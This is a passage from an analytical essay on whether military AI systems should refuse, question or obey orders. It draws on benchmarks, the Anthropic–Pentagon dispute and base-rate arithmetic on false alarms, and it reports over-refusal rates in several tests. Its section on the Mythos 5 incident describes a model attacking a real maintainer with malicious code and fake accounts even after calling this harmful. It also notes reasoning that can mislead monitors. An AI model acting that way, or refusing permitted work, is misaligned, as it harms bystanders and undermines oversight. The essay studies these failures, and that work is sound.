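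For now, it seems right for a military AI to go no further than reporting. Dursi's refusal did not save the people in the ditch, but a report could lead a senior officer to order a ceasefire while there are still people to save. A mistaken report would waste a colonel's time, which is much less serious than an AI killing soldiers because it wrongly used force to restrain them. Reporting only works if commanders want to know, and the Army tried to cover up My Lai, so the report should go to more than one place.

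In 2025, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published a broader proposal called law-following AI. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that, under this proposal, designers should build AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. O'Keefe's group wants to avoid "AI henchmen" that serve their principals regardless of the law. The agents they propose would have legal duties but not the rights of a person, and some government uses would need certification before deployment. The group prefers law to a developer's values because the public takes part in the political process that produces law.

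Hernandez Delgado thinks the legal side of this is workable but doubts the engineering. An agent that follows the letter of the law may find a way around its purpose, but following the purpose takes the moral judgement that law was meant to replace. An agent might also behave lawfully only while somebody is testing it. Law-following has a further limit for a military system, because it covers unlawful orders but not unwise or lawful-but-immoral ones. An agent that followed the law perfectly could still carry out every cruelty the law permits.

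French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, prefer to leave all decisions to people. Their AI always offers more than one option, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, because a single option starts to sound like an order. It can tell a patrol that it has detected likely civilians and remind them that the rules forbid firing unless fired upon. But people interpret the law, and they can still decide that a legal action is wrong.

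French and Lindsay's main reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer over other evidence. In one flight-simulator study they describe, people with an automated aid noticed 59 per cent of the problems it failed to announce, while people without it noticed 97 per cent. In 1988 the radar system of the American warship *Vincennes* misidentified an Iranian airliner as a fighter. The airliner was broadcasting civilian signals, but none of the eighteen people in the command crew disagreed with the system. The ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard. French and Lindsay also worry that officers who let machines make ethical decisions will lose the skill of making them.

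This design suits lawful but immoral orders very well, because it leaves them to the only participants who have a conscience. It does much less to stop a commander who wants to commit a crime. If Calley had been offered four options and the massacre was one of them, he could have picked it. If the system leaves unlawful options off the list, it is already interpreting the law and refusing by omission. It should at least show what it left out and why, so that an officer can notice a mistake.

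A machine that warns people about the law may also change their legal position. Walker-Munro argues in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that soldiers still have a duty to disobey when an order relies on an autonomous system, and must take reasonable steps to check the system's output. Australian law, like American law, excuses a service member who obeyed an unlawful order only if they had no good reason to know it was unlawful. A logged warning that families were at the fence would make that excuse very hard to use. A machine's objection can therefore matter even though the machine risks nothing by objecting, provided its objections are rare enough that people read them.

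### Who would define "lawful but immoral"

A designer can start from treaties, statutes and court rulings for unlawful orders, and from what the commander is trying to achieve for unwise ones, but has no similar starting point for orders that are lawful but immoral. The graded scheme leaves those to the recipient's conscience, so an army that buys ten thousand copies of a planning assistant has to find a substitute for conscience.

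Someone has to decide which lawful orders a military AI should object to. If the company that makes the assistant decides, a private firm's values will influence how an elected government fights. Kohn's objection to officers who put their own morality above civilian decisions applies with more force here, because the firm's engineers have sworn no oath and voters cannot remove them. If the defence ministry decides, the government chooses which of its own lawful orders its machines should object to, and may leave out the ones it expects to give. Its list could still restrain a brigade commander. The military profession could decide through the kind of consensus Braver looks for, but officers disagree about many of the cases that matter.

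Written rules about which lawful orders a military AI should refuse as immoral will be closer to a regulation than to a conscience, whoever writes them. If a ministry forbids its systems to help cut off a town's heating in winter, a commander who orders them to do so may be breaking the ministry's own rules, and the order starts to look unlawful.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The American government's position in 2026 was that suppliers should not draw this line. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, issued a new AI strategy. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. The strategy also barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers.

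American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, but the company would not accept the term. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its restrictions on military use. The company gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

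Anthropic's chief executive gave the reasons in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that today's AI is not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, though he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He also argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that where it is legal, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up". For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

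Hegseth met the company on 24 February. He called its concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (WFMD). Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the Department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The best argument on this side is that operations become uncertain when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses of it (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*), since a commander in the middle of a battle cannot stop to negotiate with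 a vendor.

Under the graded scheme, Anthropic's two restrictions rest on different objections. The surveillance restriction rests on a moral objection to something the company believes is partly lawful. The weapons restriction rests mainly on a claim that the use is unwise, and an officer with that objection would have to advise and then obey. Anthropic was therefore claiming more than the scheme allows an officer, but a company is not a subordinate and may decline to sell. Amodei said the Department was entitled to choose another contractor and offered to help with the change, which is the closest thing to exit in this dispute.

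The two sides also disagreed about which category mass surveillance belongs in. If Parnell is right that it is illegal, an "all lawful uses" term already forbids it, and Anthropic's restriction doesn't prohibit anything more. But the term permits much of what most people would call mass surveillance if Amodei is right about purchased records.

No machine refused an order in this dispute. The restrictions were contract terms, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model. The court order does mention that in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix this.

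Hegseth had set a deadline of 27 February. That afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which shut it out of defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Lin, in California, ruled for it on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, but that the Department was free to choose its own AI vendor. Days later a Pentagon official said the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

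The other case, in Washington, concerned a designation under a different statute. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because the panel split two to one and the full court has reversed similar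 rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Whatever the courts decide about the penalty, a supplier bound by an "all lawful uses" term can refuse a use only if it is illegal. A system built to the same standard would decline an order to bomb the families at the depot but carry out an order to cut off the town's heating. It could still warn the commander about the fuel or record an objection about the heating, since neither restricts what the commander may do. The term's effect also depends heavily on who decides what is lawful. If the government's own lawyers decide, the disputed boat strikes would count as lawful.

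### Separate legal and ethical requirements

Britain has nearly the opposite imbalance. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) found that the Ministry of Defence's main rulebook on AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. Companies are not obliged to make their products comply with the law of armed conflict, so they may spend years on a system that the ministry must then redesign at great expense or deploy at the risk of breaking the law. Sari and Evans want the ministry to distinguish legal from ethical considerations, work out exactly what the law requires and tell industry early.

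An engineer building these responses would need the same separation between legal and ethical requirements. One of the ministry's ethical principles is "human-centricity", which requires it to assess a system's effects on people. If a strike on the depot falls short of that principle, the engineer can't tell from a combined document whether the drone should turn back or the planning assistant should add a note to the file. Separate documents could specify that a breach of a legal requirement stops the system, while an ethical concern produces an objection that a human must answer.

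The legal requirements would remain imprecise even if they were written down. The law requires "effective" advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Sari and Evans explain that the drafters left such rules open on purpose because battles differ. But a ministry could specify which facts the machine must check and who decides the rest. For the depot, the drone would count the people within range of the blast, and a named officer would decide whether the expected deaths were too many.

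## Whether an AI could sort orders reliably enough

Even if a ministry writes down which facts a drone must check and which officer decides the rest, the drone may still carry out an unlawful strike or turn back from a lawful one. Researchers have begun to measure both errors, mostly by putting written questions to language models, so their results apply more directly to the planning assistant and the agent than to a drone that has to recognise a family in a camera image.

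### Openly unlawful requests

Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight language models 322 prompts requesting breaches of humanitarian law. They based the prompts on the 161 rules that the International Committee of the Red Cross lists as customary law. The prompts included questions about how to disguise fighters as civilians and whether guards could flog prisoners in public to deter others. Each model saw each prompt once, with no follow-up, and three other language models voted on whether its answer was a refusal.

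Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all 322 prompts. Mistral Large had the lowest refusal rate, 88.8 per cent, and answered about 36 of them. Developers have since replaced all eight models, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

The prompts were easy to classify because each one stated the crime, as an order to shoot a prisoner does. A commander who wants to hit a hospital is more likely to send coordinates without naming the target. Mavi and colleagues describe their prompts as simple, and found that models had more trouble when a request mixed unlawful aims with technical work. One prompt asked for a drone program that would find hospitals and launch missiles, and some models objected but still returned part of the code. Under the graded scheme, objecting and then complying can be appropriate only when the order is lawful.

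A model can also score well on unlawful prompts by refusing too much, and one that refused everything would score 100 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every unlawful prompt but answered only 65.5 per cent of harmless ones. Adding a short instruction about humanitarian and human rights law raised that share to 94.4 per cent.

### Legal problems that the request does not mention

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect a legal problem without being told there is one. It gave nine models 136 scenarios, based on conflicts since 1945 with the names removed, and asked for a course of action. In each scenario, the tactically attractive plan conflicted with a legal limit, for example because the enemy was using human shields or had put a military post beside a protected building. Three language models marked the answers against checklists that military lawyers had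 written.

| Model | Complied with the law | Identified the legal limit | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 90.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 84.1% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 78.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 25.4% | 1.5% |

The leading companies have released stronger models since these tests in January and February 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But the results show that refusal counts are a poor measure of lawfulness. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied with the law less often. The three closed commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario from the former Soviet Union, though those were just as violent. A scenario's subject seems to have triggered refusals more than its legality did.

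Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. The large commercial models mostly went wrong on difficult questions of proportionality. The smallest models often approved strikes on hospitals without any sign of recognising that the law protects them. This is a problem for the drone, because small models are the ones that fit on board. The models performed even worse when compressed to run on limited hardware. In its most compressed form, Llama-3.2-3B complied with the law only 7.5 per cent of the time.

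A drone or an AI agent also makes a series of choices, and a single answer cannot show their combined effect. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) therefore examines the legal and moral risk in sequences of actions that models choose in a simulated conflict.

### Refusing lawful requests

Two measurements of how often models wrongly refuse military requests gave very different results. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 legitimate queries written by US Army veterans, who chose questions that soldiers might commonly ask and that an AI would probably refuse. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8 to 98.2 per cent across the models. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and so has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose ones refuse too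 much.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American texts about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. No model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions, and most refused none. Average accuracy ranged from about 81 to 95 per cent.

Among the models given both tests, GPT-5 Mini refused none of the multiple-choice questions but 94.7 per cent of the veterans' queries. DeepSeek R1 had one of the highest refusal rates on the multiple-choice test and the lowest of any public model on the veterans' test. The choice of questions explains much of the difference, since Johns and colleagues screened out violent wording while the veterans picked topics likely to cause refusals. Neither group used a representative sample of the orders an army gives, so these figures don't measure how often a model would wrongly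 refuse real orders.

Good results on the multiple-choice test are also weak evidence of judgement. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians, and the right answer is that the rule of proportionality limits it. A model can choose that answer without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which is what the commander needs to know. The models did worse on questions that required weighing competing values or dealing with ambiguity.

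### Why rare crimes produce many false alarms

Most orders are lawful, so even a small rate of wrongful refusal causes many errors. Suppose an army gives 100,000 orders in a year, 20 of them unlawful, and an AI system refuses 95 per cent of the unlawful orders and 1 per cent of the lawful ones. It would refuse 19 unlawful orders and about 1,000 lawful ones, so fewer than one in fifty of its refusals would be correct.

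Let *u* be the share of orders that are unlawful, *c* the share of those that the system catches, and *f* the share of lawful orders that it wrongly flags. The share of its refusals that are right is then

*cu* / (*cu* + *f*(1 − *u*)).

Catching all 20 unlawful orders would barely change the result, because the 1,000 wrongful refusals would remain. For half the refusals to be right, the system could wrongly refuse only 19 of the 99,980 lawful orders, or about 1 in 5,300.

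Testers would need a very large set of lawful orders to show that a system was this accurate. A model that refused none of the 519 multiple-choice questions might still refuse as many as 0.6 per cent of similar ones, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate of wrongful refusals was below 1 in 5,300, testers would have to give the model about 16,000 lawful orders and find that it wrongly refused none of them.

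An army can reduce false alarms by checking fewer orders. Suppose all 20 unlawful orders are among 2,000 orders to use force, and the system checks only those 2,000. At the same error rates, it would make 19 correct refusals and about 20 wrongful ones, so nearly half of its refusals would be correct. But the error rate would probably be higher for these orders, since words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to trigger some of the refusals that Johns and colleagues recorded. The system would also miss unlawful orders that did not involve force, such as an order to detain a civilian without authority.

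### Asking a human instead of refusing

A question does much less harm than a wrongful refusal, provided that someone can answer it quickly. Suppose, as at the grain store, that refusing a lawful order does 1 unit of harm and carrying out an unlawful one does 9, while each question does 0.02 by taking a few minutes of an officer's time. An attentive officer stops 15 of the 19 unlawful orders that the system flags, and wrongly stops 10 of the 1,000 lawful ones. A hurried officer approves nearly everything and stops only two unlawful orders.

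| What happens when the system flags an order | Unlawful orders carried out | Lawful orders stopped | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no system, and everyone obeys | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| The system refuses | 1 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| The system asks an attentive officer | 5 | 10 | 75 |
| The system asks a hurried officer | 18 | 0 | 182 |

With these numbers, a system that refuses does more than five times as much harm as having no system. Asking an attentive officer cuts the harm by more than half, but asking a hurried one is slightly worse than not asking. Wood and colleagues warn that the way decision-support software frames a choice can undermine careful judgement, and that such software may worsen people's bias towards action. An officer who trusts the system too much could also make the opposite mistake of stopping every order it asks about.

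Outright refusal looks better when the unlawful orders are more serious. In this example, refusing does less harm than having no system if an unlawful order is more than about 53 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, and less harm than asking even the attentive officer if it is more than about 240 times as harmful. Burning a grain store may not reach that level, but a massacre probably would. This is a good reason for a machine to refuse manifestly unlawful orders without first asking for approval.

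### The Minab strike and outdated information

These calculations assume that the system has the right facts about the target. During the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026), Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the campaign. Press reports citing American officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

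It has not been established that AI caused the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

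If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, a system that only compared the order with the target file might have found no reason to refuse it. Knowing the law perfectly would not have helped, because the mistake was about the building. Li and colleagues also tested models on scenarios with missing or contradictory information, and performance fell sharply when information was missing. An outdated file is harder to deal with because it can be complete and consistent, with nothing in it to suggest an error.

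A system can still check how old its information is. It can flag that the latest photograph of a building is several years old and request a new one, even if it has no record that the building has become a school. But 1,000 targets in a day is one about every 86 seconds, so an army working at that pace would need many people to answer such requests. And if officers did ignore warnings before the strike, the system would have needed to hold the strike until somebody answered, not just send a request.

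### Recognising a wrong and declining to do it

A model may also have the right facts, say that an action would be wrong, and do it anyway. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 an exercise in hacking a simulated network to retrieve protected data. The testers had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm.

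Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulation. They took the summary of the model's work from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the exercise's scope.

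After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even after all 16. With a further section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have done better partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test.

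In the replay, the model chose a harmful way to complete a permitted task. Nobody had told it to attack the maintainer, so this was not a test of military orders. The size of the gap between words and behaviour also depended on the question, and the gap was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Still, the result undermines Li and colleagues' conclusion from their scenarios that models break the law mostly because they fail to recognise the legal limit, since an agent could name the limit correctly and still ignore it halfway through a long task. Li and colleagues' evidence is that models which identified more limits also complied with the law more often, but larger models may be better at both.

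Models can also identify a rule as bad and still refuse to help someone get around it. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4 per cent of these requests. In 57.5 per cent of cases, they engaged with the reason the rule did not deserve obedience but declined to help. These were not military tests either, but they suggest that a planning assistant might tell a lieutenant that an order exceeds the captain's authority and then refuse to help the lieutenant avoid carrying it out.

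One precaution is to have a separate system judge whether an action is lawful and block it if it isn't. Johns and colleagues recommend a separate checker that flags doubtful outputs and passes them to a human. The checker should see the facts of the strike and not rely on the agent's explanation. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with the poorly supported claim that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can make misbehaviour harder for a monitor to catch.

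### Three designs compared

The design closest to the graded scheme would have separate responses for refusing, advising and objecting. None of these tests asked models to sort orders into all three grades. Confusing unwise orders with immoral ones would usually do little harm, because the system would speak up and then comply in either case, but responding to an unlawful order that way would be a serious mistake.

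A useful test of this design would take sets of orders like those about the row of houses and change one fact at a time. Officers and military lawyers would first sort the orders independently. If they mostly agreed, and a model sorted the orders the same way and acted accordingly during long simulated missions, that would be strong evidence for separate response types. If the lawyers disagreed on half the orders, the model would often have no agreed answer to match.

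A more limited design would refuse only manifestly unlawful orders and refer every other doubtful order to a human. This fits the results better, because models are best at recognising openly unlawful requests and refusal is most worthwhile in those cases. Its main weakness is that a commander can disguise an unlawful order, for instance by giving a hospital's coordinates without saying what is there. It could also send officers more questions than they can handle.

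The army could test both weaknesses during exercises by planting disguised unlawful orders among thousands of lawful ones. The results would support this design if the system stopped or questioned nearly all the planted orders and refused fewer than about 1 in 5,300 of the lawful ones. Officers would also have to stop most of the unlawful orders referred to them, including at the end of a long shift.

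The last design would drop the classes and give every order a level of concern, say from 0 to 100. This suits orders that are slightly doubtful in several ways, and a commander could set a lower threshold for strikes than for supply runs. But a single number cannot show what the concern is about. A score of 40 might mean a 40 per cent chance that a strike is a war crime, or near certainty that a lawful plan is mediocre, and these call for very different responses. A commander tired of warnings could also raise the threshold until they stopped.

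If the score meant only the percentage chance that an order was unlawful, researchers could check it, because about one in ten of the orders that scored 10 should turn out to be unlawful. If 20 of 100,000 orders were unlawful, at most 200 could correctly score 10 or higher, so a system that gave thousands of orders such scores would be raising far too many alarms. Accurate scores would favour this design, especially if officers who saw them caught more unlawful orders than officers who saw a written question. But courts rule on very few orders, so researchers would mostly have to compare the scores with lawyers' opinions.

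On present evidence, an AI-controlled weapon should refuse only manifestly illegal orders and refer other doubts to a human officer. Rating each doubt by level of concern could help decide which ones the officer sees first. A planning assistant can safely warn about unwise or immoral orders as well, since an unnecessary warning takes the staff only a minute or so to read.

The army would also need a rule for questions that nobody answers in time. The drone above the fuel depot should keep circling or fly home, because the brigade can order the strike again later, but the families' deaths would be permanent. A ship's defences against incoming missiles have only seconds to act, so waiting for an answer would amount to refusing to fire, and the crew has to settle such doubts before switching the system on.
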